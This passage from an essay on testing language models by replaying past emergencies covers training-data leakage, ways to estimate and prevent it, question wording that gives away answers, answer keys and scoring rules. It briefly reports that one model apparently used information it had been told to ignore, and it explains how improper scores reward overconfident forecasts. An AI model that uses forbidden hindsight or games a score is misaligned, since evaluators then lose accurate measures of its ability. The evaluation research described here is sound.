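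The 52% figure may be too high, though. The instruction used the same date, January 2023, for every question, and the newer questions had outcomes at least two years later. Someone who knew nothing after that date would find events in 2025 harder to predict than events in 2023. The human scores don't rule out this explanation, because people made those forecasts within two weeks of each question opening.

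Comparing two models on the same questions gives better evidence. The outcomes came in the last three months of 2024, before DeepSeek-V3.2's training cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek-V3.2 did better, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that were new to both. DeepSeek-V3.2 evidently used information it had been instructed to ignore, but that information could have been the outcomes or just background news from that autumn.

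Better instructions may help somewhat. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) found that prompts of this kind have both potential and limits. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) got better results from prompts built around recall than from prompts for direct answers or step-by-step reasoning, on three benchmarks and three models. An improvement over weaker prompts doesn't show that the leakage has stopped, so testers shouldn't rely on prompts alone.

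### Why comparing scores before and after the cutoff fails

Testers often look for training contamination by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier events, they conclude that it remembers the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this comparison can't support that conclusion.

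The researchers ran the check on five leading models, using questions from ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasting. They used only questions whose outcomes came at least 30 days after each model's training cutoff, so none of the models could have memorised an outcome, and a sound check would have found no leakage. The researchers split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half and measured how much better the model did than human forecasters or market prices in each half. By that measure, four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061 on the Brier scale, so an auditor using the check would have wrongly found leakage in all four.

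The likely reason is that a model has more information about the period near its training cutoff. Training data that runs to June may include reports that the spring was dry and that a bridge on the main evacuation route was closed. Both facts are legitimate background for a fire in July. By the following January, the ground may be wet and the bridge open, so a fire then is a harder test for the same model. Its score falls even though its training data didn't include the outcome of either fire.

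The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff and therefore the shortest period of usable questions. When the researchers limited all five models to that period, the differences shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. GPT-5.5's difference fell from 0.061 to 0.008. The size of the apparent leakage therefore depended on how many months the questions covered.

Zhang and Stadie also prove that a model's forecasts, the outcomes, the dates and the difficulty of the questions are not enough to work out how much leakage has improved its score. Many different combinations of forecasting ability and memorised outcomes would produce exactly the same results, so adding more questions of the same kind doesn't help.

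Suppose a model's average Brier score is 0.15 on floods before its cutoff. Without leakage, its score might still be 0.15. The theorem assumes nothing about the model's ability, so it also allows for that score to be as bad as 1, in which case leakage improved it by 0.85. The plausible range is narrower, since always answering 0.5 would score 0.25. That still leaves an uncertainty of 0.10, about three times the difference between the best and worst of the four leading agents on BTF-2.

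The theorem also means that a model may have relied on memory even if its scores before and after the cutoff are equal. If the earlier floods were harder to predict, memory could have raised the model's score on them to the level it reached without memory on the later ones.

### What half a memory is worth

Zhang and Stadie use a simple formula for the effect of a partial memory. Let *h* be the forecast the model would make honestly, and *o* the outcome (1 or 0). Memory moves the forecast a fraction *w* of the way from *h* to *o*:

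forecast = (1 − *w*)*h* + *wo*

With *w* = 0 the model remembers nothing useful, and with *w* = 1 it gives the outcome with certainty. Call the honest Brier loss *b*₀, which equals (*h* − *o*)². The remaining error is only (1 − *w*) times as large as before, so the loss falls to (1 − *w*)²*b*₀. The difference between the two losses is what the memory saves:

saving = *b*₀ · *w*(2 − *w*)

Without knowing the outcome, a model might give a 30% chance that the wind will turn. The wind does turn, so the squared error of that forecast, *b*₀, is 0.7², or 0.49.

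| Fraction remembered (*w*) | Forecast | Brier loss | Share of the maximum saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.3969 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.2401 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.1225 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

At *w* = 0.5 the forecast is 0.65, which looks like a sensible, cautious estimate. But the loss has dropped from 0.49 to 0.1225, so half the memory gives 75% of the full gain. The Brier score squares the error, so the first step towards the truth reduces the loss most. Testers who look only for suspiciously confident answers would miss the effect of memory.

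The improvement in score also depends on how surprising the outcome was. If the model would have given a 90% chance of the wind turning without remembering the event, *b*₀ is only 0.01, and half a memory improves the score by 0.0075 instead of 0.3675. Leakage therefore improves scores most when an event surprised forecasters and then received heavy coverage, as many famous disasters did. An average rate of leakage over a hundred emergencies could hide a few where leakage completely changed the result.

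To test the formula, Zhang and Stadie further trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B, on the same general text and on invented news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. One copy's documents stated the outcomes, while the other's left them out but were otherwise the same. Both copies therefore gained equal background knowledge, but only one was taught the outcomes. They randomly varied the number of documents per question from 0 to 64.

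With no documents that gave the outcome, the two copies did about equally well. One document improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 documents by about 0.04, and 64 documents by 0.063. With 64 documents, the improvement was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

The formula's predictions fell within the margin of error in seven of ten comparisons. Its largest errors were on the hardest questions, where it overestimated leakage. The model had moved only about 16% of the way to the outcome on those questions, compared with about half on easier ones. Knowing the outcome could therefore help most when an event was a great surprise, but a model may also use less of what it has read about such an event. The formula also leaves out misleading memories, such as a false report that stayed in the training data.

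### Two ways to measure leakage

The theorem says that testers need some information from outside the test. Zhang and Stadie offer two estimators that supply it.

The first test compares a model's scores on questions from just before and just after its training cutoff. It assumes that the model's ability to answer without remembering outcomes changes smoothly with time, while its memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff. If the cutoff is 30 June, the model's background knowledge shouldn't be much worse for 1 July, so a sudden drop in its score between those dates suggests leakage. Statisticians call this method a regression discontinuity design.

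In the planted-memory experiment, the copy that had read the outcomes did 0.052 worse in the 90 days after the artificial cutoff than in the 90 days before it. The other copy did 0.012 worse. The first copy showed no jump at a date 120 days before the cutoff, where none was expected. So the estimator found the leakage in the right place but overestimated its size, since the actual improvement per question was 0.024.

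Part of the excess arose because "no" was the outcome in 83% of the planted documents, so the copy trained on them learned to favor "no" on every question. This lowered its scores after the cutoff, where "yes" was more common. A jump can also be too small, for example because an election was practically decided weeks before the vote, or because text about the last weeks before the cutoff may not have reached the training data yet.

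The second way to estimate leakage is to compare the model under test with another model that has seen none of the outcomes. If the model under test scores 0.06 better on earlier floods than on later ones, and the comparison model scores 0.04 better, the estimated leakage is the difference, 0.02. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The two models don't have to be equally good, but the method assumes that without leakage their scores would change by the same amount between the earlier and later events.

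That assumption is hard to satisfy. A weak model may gain little from recent background knowledge, so its scores hardly change over time. When this happens, the subtraction wrongly counts the stronger model's legitimate knowledge as leakage. When Zhang and Stadie used the old GPT-3.5 Turbo for comparison, the estimated leakage in a Qwen3.5 model rose to 0.055. With the better-matched GPT-5, they found no significant leakage in Qwen3.5 or the four other models they tested.

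Those negative results don't rule out leakage. The smallest leakage the comparison could reliably detect ranged from 0.046 to 0.098, depending on the model. Qwen3.5's training cutoff was known only to the year, so questions on both sides of the chosen date may have been in its training data.

The jump estimator showed no significant leakage in DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 when the researchers compared them with models from other companies. But it showed a jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 when they used real forecasts that two related models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1, had submitted before the outcomes were known. These forecasts are a cleaner reference because the models could not have learned the outcomes in training. However, this is a single result with only 60 questions from before the cutoff, and dates with no cutoff produced jumps of up to 0.048. Zhang and Stadie call the result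 a sign of contamination and do not claim it was intentional.

The estimator was checked on programming problems, where earlier researchers had already documented contamination. Relative to models with 2025 cutoffs, GPT-4o's success rate was 9 percentage points higher on problems from before its own cutoff than on later ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 9.5 points higher. Both models showed a significant change at their own cutoff and at no other date.

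Neither estimator can correct the replay of a single emergency. All 20 hourly decision points in the Hawaii replay are on the same side of a model's cutoff and share one outcome. Testers would need many emergencies spread over the months around the cutoff, with a probability forecast for each. They would have to rule out retrieval leakage first, because the theory assumes a model without search.

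### Ways to avoid the problem

Testers can try to prevent the leakage instead of measuring it. Four methods exist, but only two work on the strongest current models, which are not available for download.

| Method | Usable on the strongest current models? | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only events after the training cutoff | Yes | Waiting for enough emergencies | The events expire as new models come out |
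| Train a model on text up to a chosen date | No, because it produces a different model | About 2,000 GPU hours for a small model | The resulting models are much weaker |
| Correct the output at run time | No, unless the maker gives testers access to the scores for each next word | Training and running two small extra models | It may suppress honest foresight too |
| Invent or alter the emergency | Yes | Writing and checking the timeline | It can't measure how well a model forecasts real events |

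### Events after the cutoff

The most reliable method is to replay an emergency that happened after the model's training data ended. For a model with a June 2026 cutoff, Hurricane Isaias in October 2026 qualifies, but the Hawaii tsunami of July 2025 doesn't. Testers will need a later emergency for any new model whose training data includes Isaias.

The number of usable events falls quickly as models' cutoffs move later. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has a cutoff in July 2025, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which has one in January 2026. Of 2,294 prediction-market questions, 1,144 had outcomes after the older model's cutoff. Only 664 had outcomes after the newer model's cutoff, which is 42% fewer.

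The supply is even smaller for the latest models. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) has 23,777 puzzles, but only 254 were posted on or after 1 May 2026, and only 56 of those are in the test set. Even these came after the cutoffs of only six of the nine models in the study. The other three, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7, have cutoffs in June 2026, according to their makers. Major emergencies are far rarer than puzzles, so testers might have only a few floods and fires to choose from, and perhaps no tsunamis.

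A model's training cutoff can be uncertain. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, found no cutoff stated by DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai or Moonshot in the sources it examined. Companies also train models in stages. Nemotron 3 Ultra's main training data end in September 2025, but its later training used data up to May 2026. A tester who relied on the earlier date would wrongly treat a fire in January 2026 as new to the model.

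A model's knowledge can also thin out before its stated cutoff. Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *NEOQA*, gave GPT-4 Turbo weekly news quizzes without any articles. Its accuracy fell sharply around March 2023, although its stated cutoff was December 2023. Crane and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors roughly doubled in the run-up to its cutoff for most of the economic series they studied. Testers still shouldn't use events from those last months, because even a faint memory can help a model a lot. It is safer to leave a margin after the stated date, as Zhang and Stadie did with their 30 days.

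### Models trained on text up to a date

Researchers can also train a model from scratch on old text. For *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and learned from about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The web pages are dated by when Common Crawl captured them, so an earlier model can't learn from later edits.

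Teaching such a model to follow instructions creates another risk, because modern example conversations contain modern knowledge. To limit this, Yan and colleagues had a current model turn each year's web pages into questions and answers using only words from the page and a list of connecting words such as pronouns. A program rejected any pair that used other words.

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach, used for ChronoGPT-Instruct, a series of models with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. The researchers took existing example conversations and had GPT-4.1 remove any that might contain knowledge from after 1999. To check for leaks, they asked each version to complete a list of US presidents. No version named the right president for an election after its cutoff. This is reassuring but weak evidence, since the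 models also made strange mistakes about the past. For example, the 2020 version named Bill Clinton as the winner of that year's election.

These models are too weak to stand in for a current chatbot. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, the DatedGPT models that Yan and colleagues list scored 23% to 24%, no better than guessing. ChronoGPT-Instruct won only 13% to 17% of its comparisons with a small Qwen chat model trained on about 31 times as much text. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes a larger date-limited model, with 4 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens of training text. It won 53% of direct comparisons with DatedGPT and lost 47%, so tripling the size helped only modestly.

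Date-limited models are more useful for showing that leakage matters. Yan and colleagues had models label 61,290 news headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. DatedGPT versions trained only on text from before the headlines predicted the next day's prices fairly well. The 2024 version, whose training text could have included what happened next, did about 17% better on the main measure. The researchers argue that better data quality is unlikely to explain the difference.

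He and colleagues treat their models' performance as a lower bound on what is possible without leakage. If a date-limited model gave the correct warning level at one o'clock in a replay, that would show the documents alone were enough to answer the question. If it failed, the model might simply have been too weak. These models are also poor comparison models for Zhang and Stadie's second estimator, for the same reason as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

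Yan and colleagues note that nobody can add this kind of clean cutoff to a model already trained on later data. Testing DatedGPT therefore can't show an agency how a current commercial chatbot handles a fire.

### Correcting the output at run time

Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, leave the large model unchanged and adjust its output as it writes. Before each word, a language model gives every possible next word a score. Merchant and Levy train one small model on the information to forget and another on information to keep, then use the difference between their scores:

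adjusted score = large model's score + *α* × (keep model's score − forget model's score)

The number *α* sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the large model is completing "By evening the fire will reach the …" and gives "town" a score of 7 and "river" a score of 5. The forget model, trained on the evening's news, gives "town" a score of 4, and the keep model gives it 1. With *α* = 1, the large model's score for "town" falls to 7 + (1 − 4) = 4. If both small models give "river" the same score, its score stays at 5, so "river" becomes the more likely word.

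Merchant and Levy tested this on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, with two 4-billion-parameter versions as the small models. They asked which companies a firm might buy in the coming year, using 41 real takeovers that the large model had memorised. The correction significantly reduced how often the model named the company that the firm actually bought. The large model's MMLU score fell only from 77.9% to 77.6%. A variant that blocks the words on which the small models differ most scored 75.1%. With models of these sizes, the correction adds about 30% to the computation for each word, on top of the computation needed to train the small models.

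Removing a model's knowledge of 41 takeovers is much easier than removing its knowledge of everything that happened after noon on the day of a fire. For the fire, testers would have to collect text about the outcome and about everything that might reveal it. The researchers also chose takeovers that the small model had little knowledge of, because the method has less effect when the small model already has that knowledge. The method is also sensitive to formatting. If one small model predicts a company's name after "1." and the other predicts a ticker symbol, the difference between their scores is mostly noise.

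The correction could also make a model look worse than it is at forecasting emergencies. A model might warn at noon, without using hindsight, that the wind could turn, and the correction would make those words less likely because they match what happened. Testers would also need the scores for all possible next words, which companies that sell access to closed models generally don't provide.

### Invented and altered emergencies

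A model can't have learned the outcome of an invented event from its training data. Glockner and colleagues used GPT-4o to invent 15 timelines of ten events each, with 1,800 news articles. Their software generated 20 to 30 facts for each event, then wrote articles that each covered only some of them. It checked the names of people, places and organisations against Wikipedia to avoid well-known real ones.

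A model could retell a real scandal with a fictional company, so changing the names isn't enough. GPT-4o therefore proposed several incompatible ways for each story to continue, and the software picked one at random. The researchers also deleted the 42.5% of answerable questions that GPT-4o itself couldn't answer from the facts meant to be sufficient.

Even then, GPT-4 Turbo could answer some questions without reading any articles. It scored 53.6% on questions that required linking two facts through a person or organisation, but only 24.4% on questions about the time between two events, which is about what guessing among four options would give. Glockner and colleagues found no obvious clues in the questions. They suspect that text from one language model is easier for a similar model to guess. Testers should therefore also ask every question without the documents, even when the emergency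 is fictional, and count only how much the documents improve the score.

Because the researchers knew which article contained which fact, they could remove an article and see whether a model noticed. GPT-4 Turbo answered 88% of the linking questions correctly when it had all the articles. When a necessary fact was missing, it recognised this only 25% of the time. It scored 15% on questions that contained a false assumption. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, but a replay needs the same kind of test, such as a resident asking "Why did they cancel the warning?" while the warning is still in force.

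An invented emergency can test whether a model finds the latest warning, notices missing information and gives safe advice. It can't show how well a model forecasts real fires, because the writers decide where the invented fire goes. It also contains only the confusion its writers think of, and unfamiliar town names might make a model suspect it is being tested.

Altering a real emergency keeps more of the confusion. Finance researchers mask company names so that a model can't recognise the firm, as He and colleagues describe. In a replay, testers could change the names of towns and agencies and shift the dates. Zhang and Stadie expect rewriting to reduce the fraction a model remembers, but not necessarily to zero. A magnitude 8.8 earthquake that sent waves across the Pacific, for example, would still be easy to recognise with the names changed.

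Testers can check whether a model is answering from memory by changing a fact on which the answer depends. In a copy of the Hawaii timeline, for example, they could replace the 10:38 pm advisory with a bulletin that keeps the warning in force, and change the later messages to match. When the replay reaches 10:55 pm, a model that relies on the documents should report a warning. If it reports an advisory, it is probably repeating what it learned in training. A correct answer is less informative, because a model that remembers the real event may still follow a clear bulletin. Testers must also keep the altered messages out of any archive that people might mistake for the real record.

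## What to ask at each moment and how to score the answers

Carefully controlling the documents and the model's memory keeps later information from the model. That information can still affect the test through the questions and the answer key, because the people who write them usually know how the emergency ended.

### Four kinds of question

A replay can ask for facts, forecasts and advice. It can also ask what news would change the model's mind. At noon in the bushfire example, the four might look like this:

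| Kind | Question at 12:00 | What testers compare the answer with |
|---|---|---|
| Current status | Which warning level applies to the town, and when did officials issue it? | The messages in force at 12:00 |
| Forecast | What is the probability that officials will issue an Emergency Warning for the town by 18:00 today? | What had happened by 18:00 |
| Advice | Is it safe to go home? | Criteria from before the first answer came in |
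| Change of mind | What news would make you change that advice? | The model's own later answers |

The status question asks for the time of issue because a model using an outdated message can still give the correct level if the level hasn't changed since. In that case, only the time shows that the message was outdated.

The last question, about what would change the model's advice, lets testers compare its answers from one decision point to the next. Suppose the model says at noon that it would tell the resident to stay away if the wind turned or the warning level rose. By one o'clock both have happened, so testers can check whether its advice changed. If the model named the right sign and then ignored it, testers could find the fault only by comparing the two answers. An answer such as "if the situation gets worse" should score zero because it names no specific sign.

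Testers should put each question in a separate conversation. Otherwise, a model that has just listed the dangers of a wind change may give more cautious advice than it would give a resident who asked only about going home.

### The same questions or new ones

Testers can ask the same questions at every moment or write new ones each time. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) did both for the war in the Middle East that broke out in late February 2026. At each of 11 moments they asked three to five new questions, 42 in all. They also repeated five broad questions, such as whether the conflict would become a global war.

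The study scored only the new questions, which makes it hard to compare a model's performance over time. If a model did worse on 3 March than on 2 March, the questions may just have been harder. Repeating questions avoids this, but the five repeated questions in the study were too broad for anyone to check the answers.

Testers still need new questions, because an emergency produces situations that nobody anticipated at the start. A sensible compromise is to repeat a fixed set of questions and use a template to add questions about new developments. For example, whenever officials issue an alert, testers could ask the model for the probability that the alert will still be in force six hours later.

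A forecast question repeated during the replay can have a fixed deadline ("by midnight") or a moving one ("within the next six hours"). A question with a fixed deadline gets easier as the deadline approaches, so a model's score can improve even if it learns little from the news. A moving deadline keeps the difficulty steadier, but the question covers a different period each time. Fixed deadlines are better for studying how a model revises a forecast, and moving deadlines are better for comparing stages of the emergency.

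Many of the questions in the war study had no deadline. One was "Could these attacks lead to significant volatility in global oil prices?" A model might put 95% on *could* but a low probability on *would*. The question also left "significant" undefined. The prompt only included an instruction to "provide the probability" at the end, so two researchers had to read every response and extract a number by hand.

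Li and colleagues counted an event as having happened if it had occurred by the time they wrote the paper, which was at least a week after each question's date. They acknowledge that an event that hadn't happened by then could still happen later. Because all the questions shared one cutoff, events in the 27 February questions had a week longer to occur than those in the 6 March questions. The models weren't given the cutoff, so a model that correctly predicted an event for April would have lost marks. Naming the place, the deadline and the source that will settle the answer in each question removes most of these problems.

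### Wording that gives away the ending

A question can leak its own answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a visitor from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The visitor can grade the answer in 2035 only if somebody has already found alien life, so the answer must be yes.

They found the same flaw in real tests. One set contained only questions that had an answer by January 2024, such as whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Only a "yes" could have settled that question so early. At least 3.8% of the questions in that set had this flaw, as did at least 10% in another.

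Testers could easily bias a crisis replay through their choice of questions. Suppose their record of a bushfire stops at 20:00, and they keep every question that the record can answer. They would keep "Will officials cancel the warning by noon tomorrow?" only if officials had already cancelled it by 20:00. Testers can avoid this by using a question only when the record runs past its deadline, so that they could have confirmed either answer.

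Questions written from later news reports have a different problem, because news seldom mentions what didn't happen. One question in a set generated from news articles asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues subjectively estimate that more than 90% of the questions in that set were too specific in this way. Even weak classifiers got over 80% of its yes/no questions right by using shortcuts in the questions.

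A single phrase in a replay question can reveal what happened later. "When will the second wave arrive?" reveals that there was a second wave. On the third day of the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, asking how "the 12-Day War" will end gives away its length. A very precise question, such as whether the fire will cross the highway at the petrol station, suggests that something happened there.

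The best way to keep hindsight out of the questions is to have them written by someone who has seen the record only up to the as-of time. If that isn't possible, testers can pair each question with a similar one that has the opposite answer, though Paleka and colleagues found that this left many questions too specific. If the model has no memory of the event, testers can also find wording that gives away the answer by asking every question without the documents, as with invented emergencies.

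### Two answer keys

Testers can score an answer against what the evidence supported at the time or against what later happened, and the two methods can give different scores. In the bushfire example, an Emergency Warning is in force at one o'clock. The table shows two possible answers to the resident and two ways the day might have ended.

| Answer at 13:00 | The fire reaches the town | The fire stops at the river |
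|---|---|---|
| "Stay away", because of the warning | Well-founded and right | Well-founded, but the house was never in danger |
| "Go home, it will miss the town", with nothing to support it | Reckless and wrong | Reckless but right |

If fires stopped short after seven in ten such warnings, "go home" would count as correct seven times in ten under an answer key based on outcomes. Testers should therefore score advice with the key based on the evidence. They should score probability forecasts against outcomes, because luck averages out over many questions and good forecasters score better than bad ones.

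It is useful to score factual answers against two answer keys, one based on what had been published at that moment and one based on the corrected facts. If an agency publishes a wrong wave height and corrects it an hour later, a model that repeated the first figure before the correction read its sources correctly but passed on an error. Testers who record both scores can separate the model's mistakes from mistakes in its sources.

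Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LiveFact*, built a test with both keys. They collected 737 news events from November 2025 and had a language model write 4,392 claims about them, some real, some fake and some impossible to verify. The model under test judged each claim three times, with evidence from up to three days before the event's headline date, up to that date, and up to three days after it. It could answer "real", "fake" or "ambiguous". Reviewers decided which answer the evidence supported at each stage:

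| Evidence up to | Real | Fake | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days before | 346 | 348 | 3,698 |
| The headline date | 1,404 | 1,390 | 1,598 |
| 3 days after | 1,460 | 1,443 | 1,489 |

With the earliest evidence, GPT-5.2 matched the final labels on 47.6% of claims but matched what the evidence then supported on 80.7%. It had often answered "ambiguous" when that was the right answer. Llama-3.3-70B matched the final labels on 44.9% of claims but what the evidence then supported on only 23.7%, because it kept calling claims real or fake without enough evidence.

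The 80.7% is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 84.2% at that stage, higher than any of the 18 models. Xu and colleagues therefore also report macro F1, which gives the three labels equal weight. On that measure, GPT-5.2 scored 64.2 out of 100, Llama scored 33.5, and the program would score about 30. A replay with long quiet periods needs the same correction, because otherwise a model could score well by always answering "no change".

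The "ambiguous" label also combines claims that lacked evidence on Monday but had it by Thursday with claims that could never be settled, such as one that China had timed a spacecraft docking to suit television news. A crisis replay should separate "not confirmed yet" from "nobody can know". Neither answer is enough when the question is about safety, because the resident still has to decide what to do. A good answer would be "Officials haven't confirmed that the road is safe, so stay where you are until they do."

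The wording of LiveFact's claims could also leak later information. The software generated the claims with access to all the evidence, including reports from after the event, and the model under test judged the same claims at all three stages. A claim could therefore mention a development missing from the earliest evidence.

### Using other forecasters as the key

A third possible answer key is what well-informed people thought at the time. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) uses it to test whether models revise their forecasts sensibly. The test, EvolveCast, has 1,613 pairs, each matching a question from the forecasting site Metaculus with a news item. A model makes a forecast, then makes another after being shown the news item. The researchers compare the model's revision with the change in the average human forecast over the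 same period.

They chose this key because the final outcome is a poor guide to how far one piece of news should move a forecast. Suppose a forecast of rain lowers the chance that a fire will reach the town from 40% to 25%, but the fire reaches it anyway. The outcome would make the reduction look like a mistake, even though it was the right response to the news.

The models did badly. When they gave probabilities, the best of the six moved in the same direction as the human forecasters (up, down or no change) in 35% of cases, about the same as random guessing. When the researchers asked only which way the news should move the forecast, the best model scored 49%. The larger models did worse when given all the news so far instead of only the latest item, and the 49% score fell to 44%. This matters for replays because their input keeps growing.

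These results are weak evidence about current leading models, though, because the models tested had at most 8 billion parameters. The comparison also counted human changes of any size, but the models answered on a scale from 1 to 10 and couldn't express a change from 62% to 64%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models respond too weakly to news, but training contamination could produce the same pattern. The models' training cutoffs are undisclosed, and a model that partly remembers the outcome would already lean towards it before the news arrives.

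The method is promising for slow crises, such as a war or an epidemic. It would rarely work during a flood, because EvolveCast needed at least 100 human forecasts per question. A small panel of emergency managers could replace those forecasters if they worked through the same documents without knowing how the emergency ended.

### Keeping the outcome from the graders

A program can score a warning level or a probability, but advice usually has to be scored by people, whose judgments can be distorted by hindsight bias. LiveFact's reviewers were its authors, and software had already sorted the claims into real, fake and ambiguous. When the reviewers decided whether early evidence was sufficient, they knew which claims had turned out to be true.

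Besides limiting graders to the record up to the as-of time, testers should hide the model's name and control the order of grading. A grader who judges the one o'clock answer first will already know, when judging the noon answer, that the warning level rose. Each grader should therefore get either one decision point per emergency or all of them in chronological order.

Some graders will recognise the event, so testers should ask each grader whether they did and compare those graders' scores with the others'. Testers can also measure hindsight bias by giving a second group the same material with the ending included, then checking whether that group scores the same advice more harshly, and by how much.

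Testers often use a language model as a grader because it is cheap. Like the model under test, the grader may have learned the outcome in training, so its training cutoff should be before the emergency.

### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The Brier score is proper, but mean absolute error, which averages the distance between the forecast and the outcome, isn't.

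Suppose the true chance that the wind will turn is 0.7. A forecaster who states *p* has an absolute error of 1 − *p* if it turns and *p* if it doesn't. The expected error is 0.7(1 − *p*) + 0.3*p*, or 0.7 − 0.4*p*, which is lowest when *p* is 1. The expected Brier score, as already shown, is lowest when *p* is the true chance, 0.7.

| Stated probability | Expected absolute error | Expected Brier score |
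|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.42 | **0.21** |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | **0.30** | 0.30 |

A model therefore scores better on mean absolute error if it turns "probably" into "certainly". The war study used 1 minus the mean absolute error as its score, which gives the honest forecaster 0.58 and the overconfident one 0.70. Li and colleagues recognise that assertive estimates can inflate the score and advise against using it to rank the models. Anyone could recalculate the results as Brier scores from the same answers.

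Some questions have more than two possible answers, such as which alert level will be in force at midnight. *FutureSim*, which replays daily news to AI agents, uses a version of the Brier score for questions where the agent has to think of the possible answers itself. The agent lists outcomes *o* with probabilities *p*(*o*) that add up to at most 1:

Brier skill score = 1 − Σ (*p*(*o*) − *r*(*o*))²

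Here *r*(*o*) is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others. The sum covers every outcome on the list, plus the true one if the agent left it out. Higher is better. A confident correct answer scores 1, no answer scores 0, and putting everything on a single wrong answer scores −1. FutureSim's own example is the winner of the 2026 Super Bowl, the Seattle Seahawks:

| Team | Forecast A | Squared error | Forecast B | Squared error |
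|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seahawks (won) | 0.55 | 0.2025 | 0.15 | 0.7225 |
| Chiefs | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.55 | 0.3025 |
| Bills | not listed | 0 | 0.20 | 0.0400 |
| 49ers | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| **Brier skill score** | **0.725** | | **−0.075** | |

Forecast B includes the winner but scores worse than no forecast, because it gives most of its probability to other teams. FutureSim includes a proof that this score is proper. The proof also implies that a forecaster who states the true chances has an expected score equal to the sum of the squares of those chances, which can't be negative. A negative average over many questions is therefore a sign of overconfidence.

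The formula doesn't account for the order of alert levels. If a warning is in force at midnight, forecasting "advisory" is a smaller mistake than forecasting "no alert", but both get the same score.

All versions of the Brier score are also insensitive to rare disasters. If a dam has a 1% chance of failing, a forecast of 1% has an expected Brier score of 0.0099, and a forecast of 0% has 0.0100. Almost no test could detect that difference, even though the 0% forecast implies that people downstream are completely safe. Testers should check separately for forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%.

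Under a proper scoring rule, honest forecasts get the best score on average, but a model that gambles can still top a ranking. Suppose ten questions about a fire all depend on whether the wind turns, and the chance is 50%. A model that gives honest forecasts answers 0.5 throughout and scores 0.25. A model that answers as if the wind will certainly turn scores either 0 (perfect) or 1, so it has an even chance of beating the honest forecasts. Paleka and colleagues make the same point about questions that all depend on who wins a presidential election. The gamble is unlikely to succeed when the test covers many separate emergencies.

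### Late answers and dangerous answers

An answer can be correct but too late to be useful. The temporal summarization tracks of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, had to account for this. The systems read old news and blog posts in the order a crawler had collected them and issued short updates about events such as the Boston Marathon bombings. Assessors had listed the important facts about each event from the edits to its Wikipedia article, with the time of each edit.

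Aslam, Diaz and colleagues, in *TREC 2015 Temporal Summarization Track Overview*, give the formula that reduced the credit for late facts:

credit = 1 − (2/π) × arctan(delay ÷ 6 hours)

A fact that arrived at the same time as the Wikipedia edit got full credit, one that arrived six hours later got half, and one that arrived a day later got 16%. A system that was ahead of Wikipedia could get up to double credit. Systems were commonly ahead in 2014 because Wikipedia often lagged behind the news. A crisis replay should measure delays from the official message instead.

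The six-hour scale penalizes delays far too little for an evacuation. On Kauaʻi, evacuees had to stay away for 37 minutes after the tsunami warning ended. A fact that arrived 37 minutes late would keep 93% of its credit under the TREC formula. With a 15-minute scale, it would keep about a quarter.

Testers should also report delays separately, because a combined score can obscure them. In *TREC 2014 Temporal Summarization Track Overview* (Aslam, Diaz and colleagues, 2015), one system issued its first update on the 2013 floods in eastern Australia 3 hours after the event began, and another issued its first after 86 hours. The slower system's combined score was nearly twice as high (0.099 versus 0.053) because the measure depended much more on relevance and coverage than on speed.

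Testers can also measure how long a model keeps repeating a claim after its source has withdrawn it. Suppose they question the model every ten minutes after Kauaʻi's all clear at 11:15 pm. If the model still tells evacuees to stay away at 11:25 and 11:35 but not at 11:45, it repeated the old instruction for between 20 and 30 minutes. If it still gives that instruction at the last decision point, testers can only report a minimum. They should run this test both in fresh conversations and in one continuous conversation, because a model may be less likely to drop a claim it has already made to the user.

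FutureSim adds up a forecast's Brier skill score for every day the forecast stands, then averages the total over the days the question was open. An early correct forecast adds to the total each day, while a bad one reduces it each day until the agent changes it. A crisis replay could score forecasts the same way, by the minute instead of by the day.

None of these measures reflects how much harm an error could do. In the TREC tracks, a false statement that a flood was over would have counted the same as an irrelevant sentence. Advice scores should penalize a false all-clear more than a false alarm, because a false all-clear can kill someone, while a false alarm usually leads to no more than a night away from home.

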